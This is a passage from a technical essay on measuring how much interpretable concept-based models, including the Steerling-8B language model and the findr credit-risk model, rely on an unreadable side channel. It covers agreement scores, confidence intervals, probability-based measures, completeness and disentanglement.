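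The statistic exceeds 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the channel makes "yes" more common. With 100 mismatches of each kind, the statistic would have been 0, but SIS would still have been 80%. The test can therefore show which way the channel shifts predictions overall, but not how many predictions depend on it.

### How precise the estimate is

An SIS computed on a test set will differ somewhat from the SIS on all possible inputs. To limit the error, Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for $n$ independent inputs whatever the true score is:

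$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{SIS}} - \mathrm{SIS}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

For a 95% interval, the right-hand side should be 0.05, which gives

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, $\epsilon$ is 0.043, or about 4.3 percentage points. In their example of a 60% score on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra mistakenly give a 95% interval of 58% to 62%. The correct interval is 55.7% to 64.3%. With a margin of 2 points, the right-hand side of the inequality is 0.90, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. A 2-point margin at the 95% level requires about 4,600 inputs.

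Hoeffding's inequality is cautious, because it uses no information about the score itself. The usual normal approximation gives a narrower margin at a score of 60%:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \cdot 0.4}{1000}} \approx 0.030.$$

By this calculation, the 95% interval is 57% to 63%, and getting the margin down to ±2 points takes about 2,300 inputs. By the same calculation, Debot and Marra's interval is also too narrow, since it would contain the true score only about 80% of the time.

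The normal approximation is unreliable when the match rate is near 100%, as it may be for a well-regularised model. If all 1,000 labels match, it gives a margin of error of zero. The Wilson interval, which *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* uses for its rates, gives 99.6% to 100% in the same case.

Klein and colleagues recommend using the bootstrap to compute a 95% confidence interval for kappa. The researcher draws 1,000 inputs from the test set at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes kappa from their paired labels. The researcher repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the invented table, it runs from about 0.41 to 0.53. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that intervals are still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs, and wider when the classifiers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

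All these intervals assume that the test inputs are independent, and several photographs of one person would not be. They also describe only one trained model. Retraining from a different random seed gives a model with its own SIS, and a larger test set does not reduce the variation between models. Debot and Marra trained with three random seeds, which gives only a rough estimate of it.

### What the two accuracies imply

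A paper may report accuracy with and without the channel but not SIS. These two accuracies, $a$ for the full prediction and $b$ for the channel-removed prediction, still limit the values SIS can take.

If the labels differ on some input, at least one of them is wrong. The share of mismatches is therefore at most the sum of the two error rates, $(1 - a) + (1 - b)$, a bound that *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) gives for any two classifiers. In the other direction, the labels must differ wherever exactly one prediction is right, and this happens on at least $|a - b|$ of the inputs. Together these give

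$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \mathrm{SIS} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|.$$

For yes-or-no labels, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) derives the lower limit from the triangle inequality, treating each error rate as the distance between a list of predictions and the true labels. The same inequality gives the upper limit, because the distance between the two lists of predictions can't exceed the sum of the two error rates.

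Suppose the accuracy is 85% with the channel and 80% without it. SIS can then be anything from 65% to 95%. It is 95% if the channel corrects 5% of the predictions and changes no others. It is 65% if the two predictions are never wrong on the same input. In that case, removing the channel turns 20% of the predictions from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, so 35% change although accuracy falls by only 5 points.

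Reliance is therefore at least as large as the drop in accuracy. The language model that lost about 5 points on HellaSwag without its residual must have changed its answer on at least about 5% of the questions. From the accuracies alone, it could have changed every answer, because both accuracies are below 50%.

Unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the model hardly uses the channel, because its answers to individual questions may still have changed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from quantization, which shrinks language models by storing their weights with fewer bits. The researchers tested the model Vicuna-7B on Winogrande, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. The original and a 6-bit version each scored 52%, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, which means they were both wrong on 25.4%. Their results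 therefore matched on about 55% of the questions, and kappa was only about 0.1.

The share of inputs that both predictions get right cannot replace SIS, because it leaves out cases where both give the same wrong answer. On a set of science questions, the original Mistral-7B and its 6-bit version were both right on 68.2% of the questions, and Rababah and colleagues infer that the other 31.8% of decisions flipped. But their accuracies were 80.8% and 71.0%, so both versions were wrong on 16.4% of the questions, presumably with the same answer in some cases. The share of changed answers therefore lies between 15.4% and 31.8%.

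When both accuracies are high, SIS can vary only within a narrow range. If the accuracies are 98% and 97%, SIS must be at least 95%. A high SIS on an easy task with complete concepts may therefore show only that the label predictor can solve the task with or without the channel.

### Changes in probability that leave the label alone

SIS ignores any change in probability that doesn't cross the threshold. If removing the channel lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.55, the label stays the same, although the model has gone from fairly sure to nearly undecided. A fall from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the label, although the channel made almost no difference. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use nearly the same pair of cases to argue that measures of model similarity should account for probabilities.

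The result also depends on the threshold. If a lender approved loans only above 0.6, the decision would instead change in the first case and not in the second.

Three common measures use the probabilities directly. Write $p$ for the full prediction and $q$ for the channel-removed one. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)|.$$

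For a yes-or-no label, this is simply the change in the probability of "yes". The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence weights the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities by the full prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

The difference in log loss is $\log p(y^*) - \log q(y^*)$, where $y^*$ is the true label. It is positive when the channel raised the probability of the true label and negative when the channel lowered it.

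| Probability of "yes" with → without the channel | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Label at a threshold of 0.5 | same | changed |
| Total variation | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| KL divergence | 0.293 | 0.003 |
| Difference in log loss if the truth is "yes" | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| Difference in log loss if the truth is "no" | −1.50 | −0.08 |

All three measures rank the first case as the larger change, but the ratio between the two cases is about 9 for total variation and about 90 for KL divergence. When a small change in the probabilities doubles, total variation doubles and KL divergence roughly quadruples. A few large changes can therefore dominate an average of KL divergences. Suppose the full prediction is 0.50 on every input. Moving it to 0.52 on every input gives an average KL divergence of 0.0008, and moving it to 0.70 on 1% of inputs gives 0.0009. The average total variation is 0.02 for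 the first change and 0.002 for the second.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured how much this matters in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 language models, counting how often a copy's most probable next token (a word or piece of a word) differed from the original's. The share of changed tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. The share scaled only with the square root of KL divergence, and the conversion factor varied fourfold between combinations of model and text. For two copies measured on different models and texts, ranking by KL divergence gave the wrong order 11% of the time, compared with 1% for total variation.

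The ratio near 1 probably won't hold for auxiliary channels. Felicio's explanation of the ratio depends on compression disturbing a model's outputs roughly as random noise would. Removing a channel can instead shift every prediction in the same direction. If it lowered the probability of every predicted label from 0.90 to 0.55, the average total variation would be 0.35, but no labels would change.

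One of Felicio's results holds for any kind of change. A label can change only if the total variation on that input is at least half the gap between the two most probable labels. At 0.90 against 0.10 the gap is 0.80, so a change takes a total variation of 0.40, and 0.35 falls just short. Averaged over inputs, this gives a limit on reliance for any gap size $h$:

$$1 - \mathrm{SIS} \;\le\; F(h) + \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{h},$$

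where TV is now the average and $F(h)$ is the share of inputs whose gap is smaller than $h$. If 10% of inputs have a gap below 0.5 and the average total variation is 0.03, at most 22% of the labels can change. The limit is loose. Felicio's models typically reached only 16% of it.

Another drawback of KL divergence is that it can be infinite for some channel models. This happens when the channel-removed prediction gives zero probability to a label that has nonzero probability in the full prediction, which is possible when the last step applies logical rules to yes-or-no concepts. Total variation never exceeds 1. Debot and Marra mention both total variation and a symmetric form of KL divergence, but as training terms, not as scores to publish.

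The difference in log loss instead measures whether the channel improves the predictions. Like Fisher and colleagues' ratio, its average can miss heavy reliance when gains and losses cancel. It is most useful alongside the KL divergence, because the two averages are equal if the full model's probabilities are accurate. If the average difference in log loss is clearly smaller, the channel is making the model more confident than the results justify.

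Goel and colleagues combine probabilities with a correction for chance in a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It starts from the probability that two labels match when one is drawn at random from each prediction, $\sum_y p(y)\,q(y)$. They designed CAPA to compare different language models, and it doesn't suit measuring reliance. Suppose a model always gives the correct one of two answers a probability of 0.6, with or without the channel. The two labels match with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0, which means agreement no better than chance, even though the channel changes nothing. Total variation is also 0, which correctly indicates that the two predictions are the same.

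There is still a case for counting labels. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), which compares compressed language models with their originals, measures both KL divergence and "flips", answers that change from right to wrong or wrong to right. It defends flips by arguing that users usually care about the answers, not the probabilities behind them. Debot and Marra likewise value SIS because anyone can understand it and decide whether the figure is high enough to trust the model.

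### What to publish with the score

SIS should be reported with its confidence interval, the number of test inputs, and the replacement used to produce the channel-removed predictions. Four other results help prevent the misreadings described above: the score for each label, a chance-corrected score, the average total variation, and the accuracy with and without the channel. All four can be computed from the same two runs, and only the accuracies need true labels.

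Per-label scores are noisy when there are many classes. With 6,000 test photographs of 200 species, each species has about 30 photographs, so the Hoeffding margin for a single species is about 25 points. Grouping similar species or publishing the spread of the scores is more sensible than drawing conclusions about any one species.

Together, these results can also suggest what the channel is doing. If SIS is high but the average total variation is large, the concepts mostly determine the label and the channel determines the confidence, which matters wherever people act on the probability. A low SIS with a small total variation suggests that many inputs are borderline, so almost any disturbance would change their labels. If SIS is low but the two accuracies are equal, the channel changes many answers without making more of them correct, so removing it would not reduce accuracy on that test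 set.

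## Scores for models whose two paths add together

In most of the models so far, the label predictor could combine the concepts and the channel in any way, so measuring reliance took two runs. Some models, such as the hybrid post-hoc model (PCBM-h), instead compute one score from the readable path and another from the channel, and add them. A single run then gives the channel's part of the total. A language model and a credit model from 2026 come with measures based on this property. In both models, a path's share of the score can differ a lot from its effect on the decision.

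### How Steerling-8B splits a prediction

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* presents Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. At each position in a text, the model computes a hidden state, a vector of 4,096 numbers that summarises the position and its context. An ordinary language model multiplies this vector by a weight vector for each token to get the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. Steerling-8B first writes the hidden state $h$ as a sum of three vectors:

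$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $\hat k$ is the sum of learned vectors for 33,732 known concepts, each weighted by a small network's estimate of how active the concept is. An automatic annotator labelled these concepts in the training text. The vector $\hat u$ has the same form, but its 101,196 "unknown" concepts have no labels. Guide Labs trained them to reproduce the part of $h$ that the labelled concepts don't capture. The residual $\varepsilon$ is $h$ minus both vectors.

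Since the last step is linear, the logit of a token $y$ with weight vector $W_y$ splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y = k_y + u_y + r_y.$$

Here $k_y$, $u_y$ and $r_y$ are the products of $W_y$ with $\hat k$, $\hat u$ and $\varepsilon$. The first two terms split further into one term per concept, without approximation. In an invented example, a concept for book publishing has an activity of 0.8, and the product of its vector with the weights for "paperback" is 2.5, so the concept adds 2.0 to that token's logit.

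Guide Labs summarises the split in a score called concept contribution:

$$\frac{|k_y| + |u_y|}{|k_y| + |u_y| + |r_y|},$$

averaged over predictions on held-out text. It rose from 0.62 to 0.85 during pretraining. It reached 0.876 after a further 150 billion tokens of training, and 0.893 after Guide Labs trained the model to follow instructions.

The three vectors always add up to exactly $h$, because the residual is defined as the difference. So unless someone edits a concept or removes the residual, the finished model gives the same output as if $h$ had never been split. The ordinary language modelling loss would also be the same for any split, so Guide Labs needed something else to keep the residual small. One method was dropout on the residual, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training. Guide Labs raised the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 for the 150 billion extra tokens,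 and the contribution rose by 0.025 during that stage. But the data, the masking of the training text and the number of active concepts changed at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from dropout.

### Logit share and the chosen token

A high contribution doesn't mean that the model would choose the same token without the residual. Suppose two tokens compete, with these invented logits:

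| | Known concepts | Unknown concepts | Residual | Logit | Logit without the residual | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 5 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Token B | 6.5 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 100% |

The full model predicts A, and three quarters of A's logit comes from concepts. Removing the residual changes the prediction to B and, if all other tokens have negligible probability, lowers the probability of A from 82% to 38%.

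The score can also understate the concepts' contribution. Suppose the concepts give A a logit of 6 and B a logit of 6.5, and the residual adds 6 to both. The concept contribution is only about 50%, even though the residual doesn't affect the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting the residual's average over all tokens before computing the share would avoid this.

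Whether the choice changes depends on the residual's part of the lead. If the full model chooses $y$, removing the residual makes a rival $y'$ overtake it when

$$r_y - r_{y'} > \ell_y - \ell_{y'}.$$

In the table, the residual gives A a lead of 2 over B, and A's total lead is only 1.5.

The formula also uses absolute values, so it can overstate the concepts' role when their effects cancel out. If the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the unknown concepts subtract 9 and the residual adds 1, the concepts' contribution is 95%, even though the residual supplies half of the final logit of 2. Guide Labs penalises correlation between $\hat k$ and $\hat u$ partly to keep the two from carrying overlapping information. After the instruction training, this correlation measure had nearly doubled, from 1.55 to 2.86, while the concepts' contribution rose. Some of that rise could therefore reflect more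 overlap between the concept vectors rather than a smaller role for the residual.

Counting how often the most probable token changes would avoid all of these problems. It takes little extra compute, because only the last multiplication has to run again, on $h - \varepsilon$. The share of positions where the most probable token stays the same is the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) for next-token choices.

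Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that dropping the residual from the finished model had "only a small effect" on several benchmarks. This is better evidence of low reliance than the contribution of over 84% that the paper also reports, because the residual was actually removed. But the test compares accuracies, which can stay the same while individual answers change. Benchmark questions also offer a few fixed answers, whereas in open text the model chooses among about 100,000 tokens, so a small shift in the logits has more chances to change the result.

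Dropping the residual is the same as replacing it with zero. This is less risky here than in a model with a neural label predictor, because a sum can't behave erratically at values that were absent from training. The average residual would still be a better replacement, since zero also removes constant effects such as a boost to common words.

### Concepts without labels

The contribution counts both known and unknown concepts. If the known concepts add 2 to a logit, the unknown concepts 5 and the residual 1, the contribution is 87.5%, although the known concepts supply only 25%. The 25% figure is the relevant one for a reader who wants to know how much of a prediction comes from quantities with agreed meanings.

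*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes how Guide Labs tries to find meanings for the unknown concepts by multiplying each concept's vector by the token weights and looking at which tokens come out highest. Many of the resulting names may be accurate, but Guide Labs assigns them after training, and nothing in training tied the concepts to them. By Debot and Marra's definition, the unknown concepts belong to the auxiliary channel together with the residual. The documentation of Guide Labs' software package describes $\hat u$ as "residual features".

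An experiment on a smaller model shows how much the score depends on these unlabelled units. To save memory, Guide Labs compressed the vectors of the unknown concepts, which confines $\hat u$ to a 256-dimensional subspace of the 2,304-dimensional hidden state. The contribution fell from about 0.90 to 0.80, while the benchmark scores and a rating of how well the known concepts' vectors matched their names stayed the same. The contribution fell because the unlabelled units reconstructed the hidden state less closely, so the drop doesn't measure how much the model uses its labelled concepts.

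A worse model can also have a perfect score. The small model trained without a residual had a contribution of 1.0 by construction, because only $\hat k + \hat u$ reached its output, but its HellaSwag accuracy was lower, at 0.31 compared with about 0.36 with a residual. Guessing among HellaSwag's four possible endings gives 0.25, so the drop was nearly half of the advantage over guessing. Guide Labs trained the two models separately, so the comparison shows what Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance, not how much a single model depends on its residual.

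An earlier description of the design, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual at the output. The model rebuilt the hidden state from known and unknown concepts only, and the paper stated that every prediction must go through concepts. That is true by the paper's definition of a concept, but the unknown concepts, which are unlabelled, could still carry almost any information.

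### Does the contribution grow with scale?

Guide Labs argues that larger models route more of each prediction through concepts. The evidence is a set of smaller models, some of which predict the next token as most language models do, while others fill in masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does. For each kind, Guide Labs fitted a curve of the form

$$m(C) = e - A\,C^{-\beta},$$

where $m$ is the concept contribution, $C$ is the training compute and $e$ is the limit that the contribution approaches. Contribution rose with compute for both kinds, but the curve explained only 63% of the variance between next-token models and 50% between masked-token models ($R^2$ of 0.63 and 0.50).

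Steerling-8B used roughly 250 times as much compute as the largest of the smaller models. The curve predicted a contribution of 0.915, but the measured value was 0.876. The residual's share was therefore 12.4%, nearly one and a half times the predicted 8.5%.

A second fit, which treats the number of parameters and the number of training tokens separately, did better, explaining 78% and 88% of the variance and predicting 0.844 for Steerling-8B. The two fits give different limits for masked-token models at larger scales. The first puts the limit at 1.00, with a 90% interval from 0.85 to 1.00, so the residual's share would eventually vanish. The second puts it at 0.864, with an interval from 0.852 to 0.882, so the share would level off at around 14%. Steerling-8B is already slightly above that second limit, though within its interval. Its training also differed from that of the smaller models,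 which had a residual dropout rate of 0.3 from the start. I read the results as good evidence that contribution rises with scale over the range tested, but weak evidence about its limit.

### Why an additive split can be arbitrary

Lenders have long estimated the risk of default with logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of features such as income. Anyone can inspect the weights, but a weighted sum misses curved effects and interactions between features. Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, add a neural network to the sum. Their model, findr, computes the log-odds of default as

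$$\eta = \underbrace{\beta_0 + x^\top \beta}_{\eta^{\mathrm{str}}} + \underbrace{d(z)}_{\eta^{\mathrm{unstr}}},$$

where $x$ contains the features for the linear part and $z$ the inputs to the network $d$. The log-odds are positive when the probability of default is above 50%. The network can receive the same features as the linear part, or others such as text.

If both parts receive the same features, many different splits can produce the same predictions. Suppose the log-odds are $2x$ for a single feature with an average of zero. The linear part could be $2x$ and the network zero, or the linear part could be $-x$ and the network $3x$. The training loss doesn't favour either split because it is the same for both. But in the second split the linear weight has the wrong sign, and removing the network reverses every decision. SIS would be 100% for the first split and 0% for the second, although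 both give the same function of the input.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues solve this by making the network's output orthogonal to the linear part. Before the network's last layer, they take each of its hidden features, regress it on $x$ across all the applicants, and keep only the regression errors. If $H$ holds the hidden features, with one row per applicant, this is

$$H^{\perp} = (I - QQ^\top)\,H,$$

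where the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the features in $x$ together with a constant. The last layer adds up the columns of $H^\perp$ with learned weights. Its output is therefore uncorrelated with every feature in $x$, and the network can no longer express a linear effect. Regressing $3x$ on $x$ leaves no error, so the linear part has to carry the whole $2x$. A curved effect such as $x^2$ stays in the network, apart from any straight-line trend it contains.

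It follows that $\beta$ contains exactly the weights one would get by regressing the full model's log-odds on the features. These weights describe the average linear trend of the whole model, which isn't always the effect of the features themselves. Suppose the network also reads the text of loan applications and can tell from it who is unemployed. Unemployed applicants tend to have lower incomes, so the weight on income includes part of the effect of unemployment.

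### Three diagnostics for findr

Orthogonality makes the split unique, but the network may still account for most of the score. Medina-Olivares and colleagues therefore use three measures of how much the linear part explains.

The explained variability ratio (EVR) is the linear part's share of the variance of the log-odds:

$$\mathrm{EVR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\eta^{\mathrm{str}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\eta^{\mathrm{str}})}{\mathrm{Var}(\eta^{\mathrm{str}}) + \mathrm{Var}(\eta^{\mathrm{unstr}})}.$$

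The second form holds because the two parts are uncorrelated. Unlike Steerling-8B's contribution, the ratio is unaffected by any constant that a path adds to every score. It also equals the $R^2$ from regressing the full log-odds on the features, so a researcher could compute it for any neural network, with or without a separate linear part. It measures how close the fitted function is to linear.

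The decision disagreement rate (DDR) is the share of applicants for whom the predictions of the linear part and the full model fall on different sides of the 50% threshold. It equals 1 − SIS when the network's output is replaced with zero. Replacing the output with its average gives the same result, because that average is zero over the applicants once the intercept has absorbed any constant.

The counterfactual sign error rate (CSER) tests whether the weights have the right sign. For each feature, the researchers change its value by a fixed amount in the direction that should raise the risk according to its weight. CSER is the share of applicants for whom the full model's log-odds fall instead. If the weight on debt is positive, for example, CSER is the share of applicants whose predicted risk falls with more debt.

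In a simulation with 10,000 cases and six features, the diagnostics worked as intended. When the true log-odds were linear, EVR was 1.000 and both error rates were zero. When the true log-odds also included curved effects and interactions, EVR fell to 0.556, 12.3% of the decisions changed without the network, and the sign error rate for the worst feature was 3.8%.

The model can also include a fairness penalty, which brings the score distributions of two groups closer together. In the nonlinear simulation, a penalty strength of 1 made the linear part match the decisions more closely, with only 6.8% of them changing. However, its sign error rate for the effect of the worst feature rose to 42.4%.

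The results below are for eight public credit datasets, without the fairness penalty. They are averages over ten training runs, measured on test data.

| Dataset | Default rate | EVR | Decisions changed (DDR) | Sign errors, worst feature (CSER) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 22.1% | 0.527 | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 0.399 | 3.4% | 21.5% |
| South German | 30.0% | 0.957 | 3.0% | 15.8% |
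| Vehicle Loan | 21.7% | 0.805 | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| MyHome | 40.0% | 0.935 | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Thomas | 26.4% | 0.981 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| UK Credit | 4.0% | 0.749 | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 26.1% | 0.946 | 2.8% | 4.4% |

EVR is lowest on the two datasets where the network improves predictions most. Accuracy here is AUC, the probability that the model scores a random defaulter higher than a random non-defaulter. Compared with logistic regression, findr raised AUC from 0.722 to 0.774 on the Taiwan data and from 0.669 to 0.850 on Give Me Some Credit. On the other six datasets the gain was about 0.01 or less.

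The disagreement rates are low throughout, even where the network accounts for most of the variance. Medina-Olivares and colleagues conclude that on Give Me Some Credit, Vehicle Loan and UK Credit, the network mainly changes the scores and has little effect on the decisions. This conclusion depends heavily on the 50% threshold. In UK Credit, 4% of applicants default. If the predicted probabilities also average 4%, at most 8% of applicants can have a probability of 50% or more, so the linear part and the full model will agree on nearly everyone, almost regardless of what the network does. This is the same problem as agreement on a common label.

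A rough calculation shows how much the threshold could matter. If both parts of the score were normally distributed and the threshold were at the average score, the share of changed decisions would be

$$\frac{\arccos\sqrt{\mathrm{EVR}}}{\pi}.$$

For UK Credit this gives 17%, compared with a measured rate of zero. Even an EVR of 0.95 gives 7%. Real credit scores aren't exactly normal, and few lenders would reject half of their applicants, but many would reject people whose risk of default is well below 50%. Medina-Olivares and colleagues point out that lenders' thresholds shift with loan capacity, regulation and appetite for risk, which is why their fairness penalty acts on the whole distribution of scores. The disagreement rate also depends on the threshold, so a lender should compute it at the threshold it uses.

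Comparing the two scores at equal rejection rates would also help. The linear part varies less than the full score. On Give Me Some Credit, its standard deviation is about 63% of the full score's ($\sqrt{0.399}$). If the threshold is far above the average, fewer people will be rejected using the linear part than using the full score, even if both rank people in the same order. Rejecting the riskiest 10% under each score, for example, would show whether the network changes who gets a loan or only how extreme the scores are.

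The sign error rate (CSER) doesn't depend on a threshold, and it shows a problem in UK Credit that the disagreement rate misses. For the worst feature, the weight gives the wrong direction for 43% of applicants. How serious this is depends on the size of the effect, which CSER doesn't measure. A weight close to zero indicates little effect on risk, and a tiny contribution from the network can reverse it, so a high error rate there may be harmless. The same rate for a feature with a large weight would mean that the network reverses one of the main effects in the model's explanation for many applicants. Publishing each feature's weight and the typical size of the reversals next to its error rate would distinguish the two cases.

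## How reliance differs from related measures

Researchers also judge models with a channel by estimating how much task information the concepts hold, keeping concept information out of the channel, correcting the concepts to see whether accuracy improves, or comparing weights. A model can do well on any of these and still take many of its answers from the channel, so a good result does not show that reliance is low.

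### The completeness score

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed a completeness score:

$$\tau = \frac{I(y; c)}{I(y; c, x)}.$$

The score divides the information that the concepts provide about the label by the information that the concepts and the input provide together. It is 1 if the input adds nothing to the concepts and 0 if the concepts provide no information about the label.

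Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for photographs, so Havasi and colleagues estimate them with the model itself. They train a small network, $q(z \mid c)$, to guess the channel's value from the concepts, and compare the model's predictions under the guessed and the real values:

$$\tau \approx \frac{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid c)}\, p(y \mid c, z)\big]}{H(y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\, p(y \mid c, z)\big]}.$$

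Here $H(y)$ is the entropy of the label, which is 7.64 bits for 200 equally common bird species. If the model's average log loss is 0.64 bits with the real channel value and 2.64 bits with the guessed one, the score is 5.00/7.00, or about 0.71.

In Havasi and colleagues' bird experiments, the score reached 1 before the accuracy from the true concepts stopped rising. They explain that some concepts, such as belly colour, may not be visible in a photograph. Adding such a concept helps a model that receives its true value, but leaving it out doesn't omit any information that was in the photograph.

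Havasi and colleagues also recommend the score for measuring how much a model relies on its channel. If the estimate is below 1 and the guessing network is good, the model must be using something in the channel that the concepts lack. But an estimate of 1 can mean either that the model ignores the channel or that it takes every answer from a channel that repeats the concepts. If the model ignores the channel, the estimate is 1 even for a very incomplete concept set, because the numerator and denominator are then equal.

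### Two unreadable models with perfect completeness

Debot and Marra give two examples in which completeness is high but the prediction is unreadable. In one, a linear residual model (LRM) copies its label from a single channel neuron. The concepts contain everything the task needs, and the neuron's value can be worked out from them, so $q(z \mid c)$ can reproduce it and completeness is 1. If a constant replaces the neuron's value, the model gives every input the same label, so the Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is 50% when "yes" and "no" are equally common.

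The other example is the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), whose rule for an input may even be always true. Suppose the label is "yes" when at least three of five concepts are true. The network could produce an "always true" rule for every "yes" input and a rule requiring some false concept for every "no" input. The concepts determine the label and therefore which rule to produce, so completeness is 1. Every rule is short and gives the right answer, but the network has already computed that answer before the rule is applied.

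SIS detects reliance on the auxiliary channel. A researcher can remove the channel by applying one fixed rule to all inputs. If each concept is true half the time, independently of the others, no fixed list of required concepts matches the full model on more than 22 of the 32 possible settings, or 69%. A DCR model that produced the same rule for every input would score 100%, because its rule would not depend on the photograph.

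### Is a channel that repeats the concepts harmless?

Havasi and colleagues treat a prediction as fully explained by the concepts when the channel's value is inferred from them. This is reasonable for some purposes, such as when a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model used any information beyond a list of permitted features. A channel that only repeats those features adds no information, so completeness is the appropriate measure, and a low SIS would be a false alarm.

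Debot and Marra reply that people can't tell what an embedding represents, even if all its information is also in the concepts. This seems inconsistent with their own definitions, under which a plain bottleneck is representation-interpretable even if its label predictor is a neural network. The hidden layers of that network are also unreadable encodings of the concepts, and a channel computed from the predicted concepts alone would be part of such a network.

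A better reason for concern is that the channel in these models comes from the photograph, not from the predicted concepts. The channel and the concepts may agree on the test data but diverge on unfamiliar photographs. They also diverge when a user corrects a concept, because the channel keeps its old value. The dependence is therefore harmless to someone who only wants to know what information the model used on familiar data, but not to someone who wants to trace or correct its decisions.

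Espinosa Zarlenga argues more broadly that claims that leakage makes a model less interpretable are often unfalsifiable, because researchers haven't agreed on a measurable definition of interpretability. SIS partly meets this objection, since anyone can test whether a model's labels change without its channel. Whether such a change matters still depends on what the user needs.

### Keeping concept information out of the channel

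Disentanglement means training the channel to carry only information that the concepts lack. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, compared three ways to do this. Whitening transforms the concept and channel values so that they are uncorrelated. A covariance penalty discourages correlation between concepts and channel during training. The third method penalises an estimate of their mutual information,

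$$I(C; Z) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(c, z)\,\|\,p(c)\,p(z)\big),$$

which is zero only if the two are independent. Correlation is a weaker test. If the channel is 0 whenever a concept is false, and −1 or +1 equally often when it is true, the correlation is zero although the channel reveals the concept completely.

They then measured accuracy after replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones or with those of a random other image, or after putting random values in the channel. The bird dataset has a complete concept set. For CIFAR-100, the concepts are 20 groups of five classes each, so even perfect knowledge of the group allows only 20% accuracy.

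| Accuracy (%) in Zabounidis and colleagues | Ordinary | True concepts | Random concepts | Random channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no channel | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| Birds, ordinary channel | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Birds, whitening | 79 | 96 | 60 | 22 |
| Birds, mutual-information penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
| CIFAR-100, no channel | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary channel | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
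| CIFAR-100, mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

On the bird data, the mutual-information penalty made the model depend much more on its concepts. Replacing the channel's values with random ones still lowered accuracy from 76% to 44%, so it changed at least 32% of the model's predicted labels. Some of that drop may come from misleading values rather than missing information, and less misleading replacements might change fewer labels.

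Debot and Marra argue that disentanglement does not guarantee low reliance, because the channel can still carry task information unrelated to the concepts. On CIFAR-100, for example, even a perfectly disentangled channel would have to convey which of the five classes in a group is correct. With the mutual-information penalty, random channel values lowered accuracy by 49 points.

They also argue that disentanglement isn't necessary. A label predictor that ignores the channel has no reliance on it, whatever the channel contains. A less obvious example is the Concept Memory Reasoner (CMR) with the earlier rulebook for "exactly one of three concepts is true", which has one rule per concept. The channel must encode which concept is true to select the right rule, so it contains a lot of concept information. Yet the selected rule and the whole rulebook give the same answer on every input, and SIS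 is 100%.

Disentangling this channel would make the selection independent of the concepts. If the three "yes" cases are equally common, the model would then select the right rule only a third of the time and get the other "yes" inputs wrong. SIS would also fall, because the whole rulebook would still output "yes" for all of these inputs.

Debot and Marra's experiments don't include a disentangled model, so they don't show how much accuracy rule-based models would lose in practice. For models with an embedding as their channel, the loss seems modest. In the 2023 experiments, the mutual-information penalty lowered accuracy by 3 points on the birds and 5 on knee X-rays, and didn't lower it on CIFAR-100. *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis et al., 2026) reports that on five datasets this kind of penalty restored reliance on the concepts without reducing predictive performance.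 These results are consistent with the argument about CMR, since an embedding doesn't have to select a rule.

### Correcting concepts

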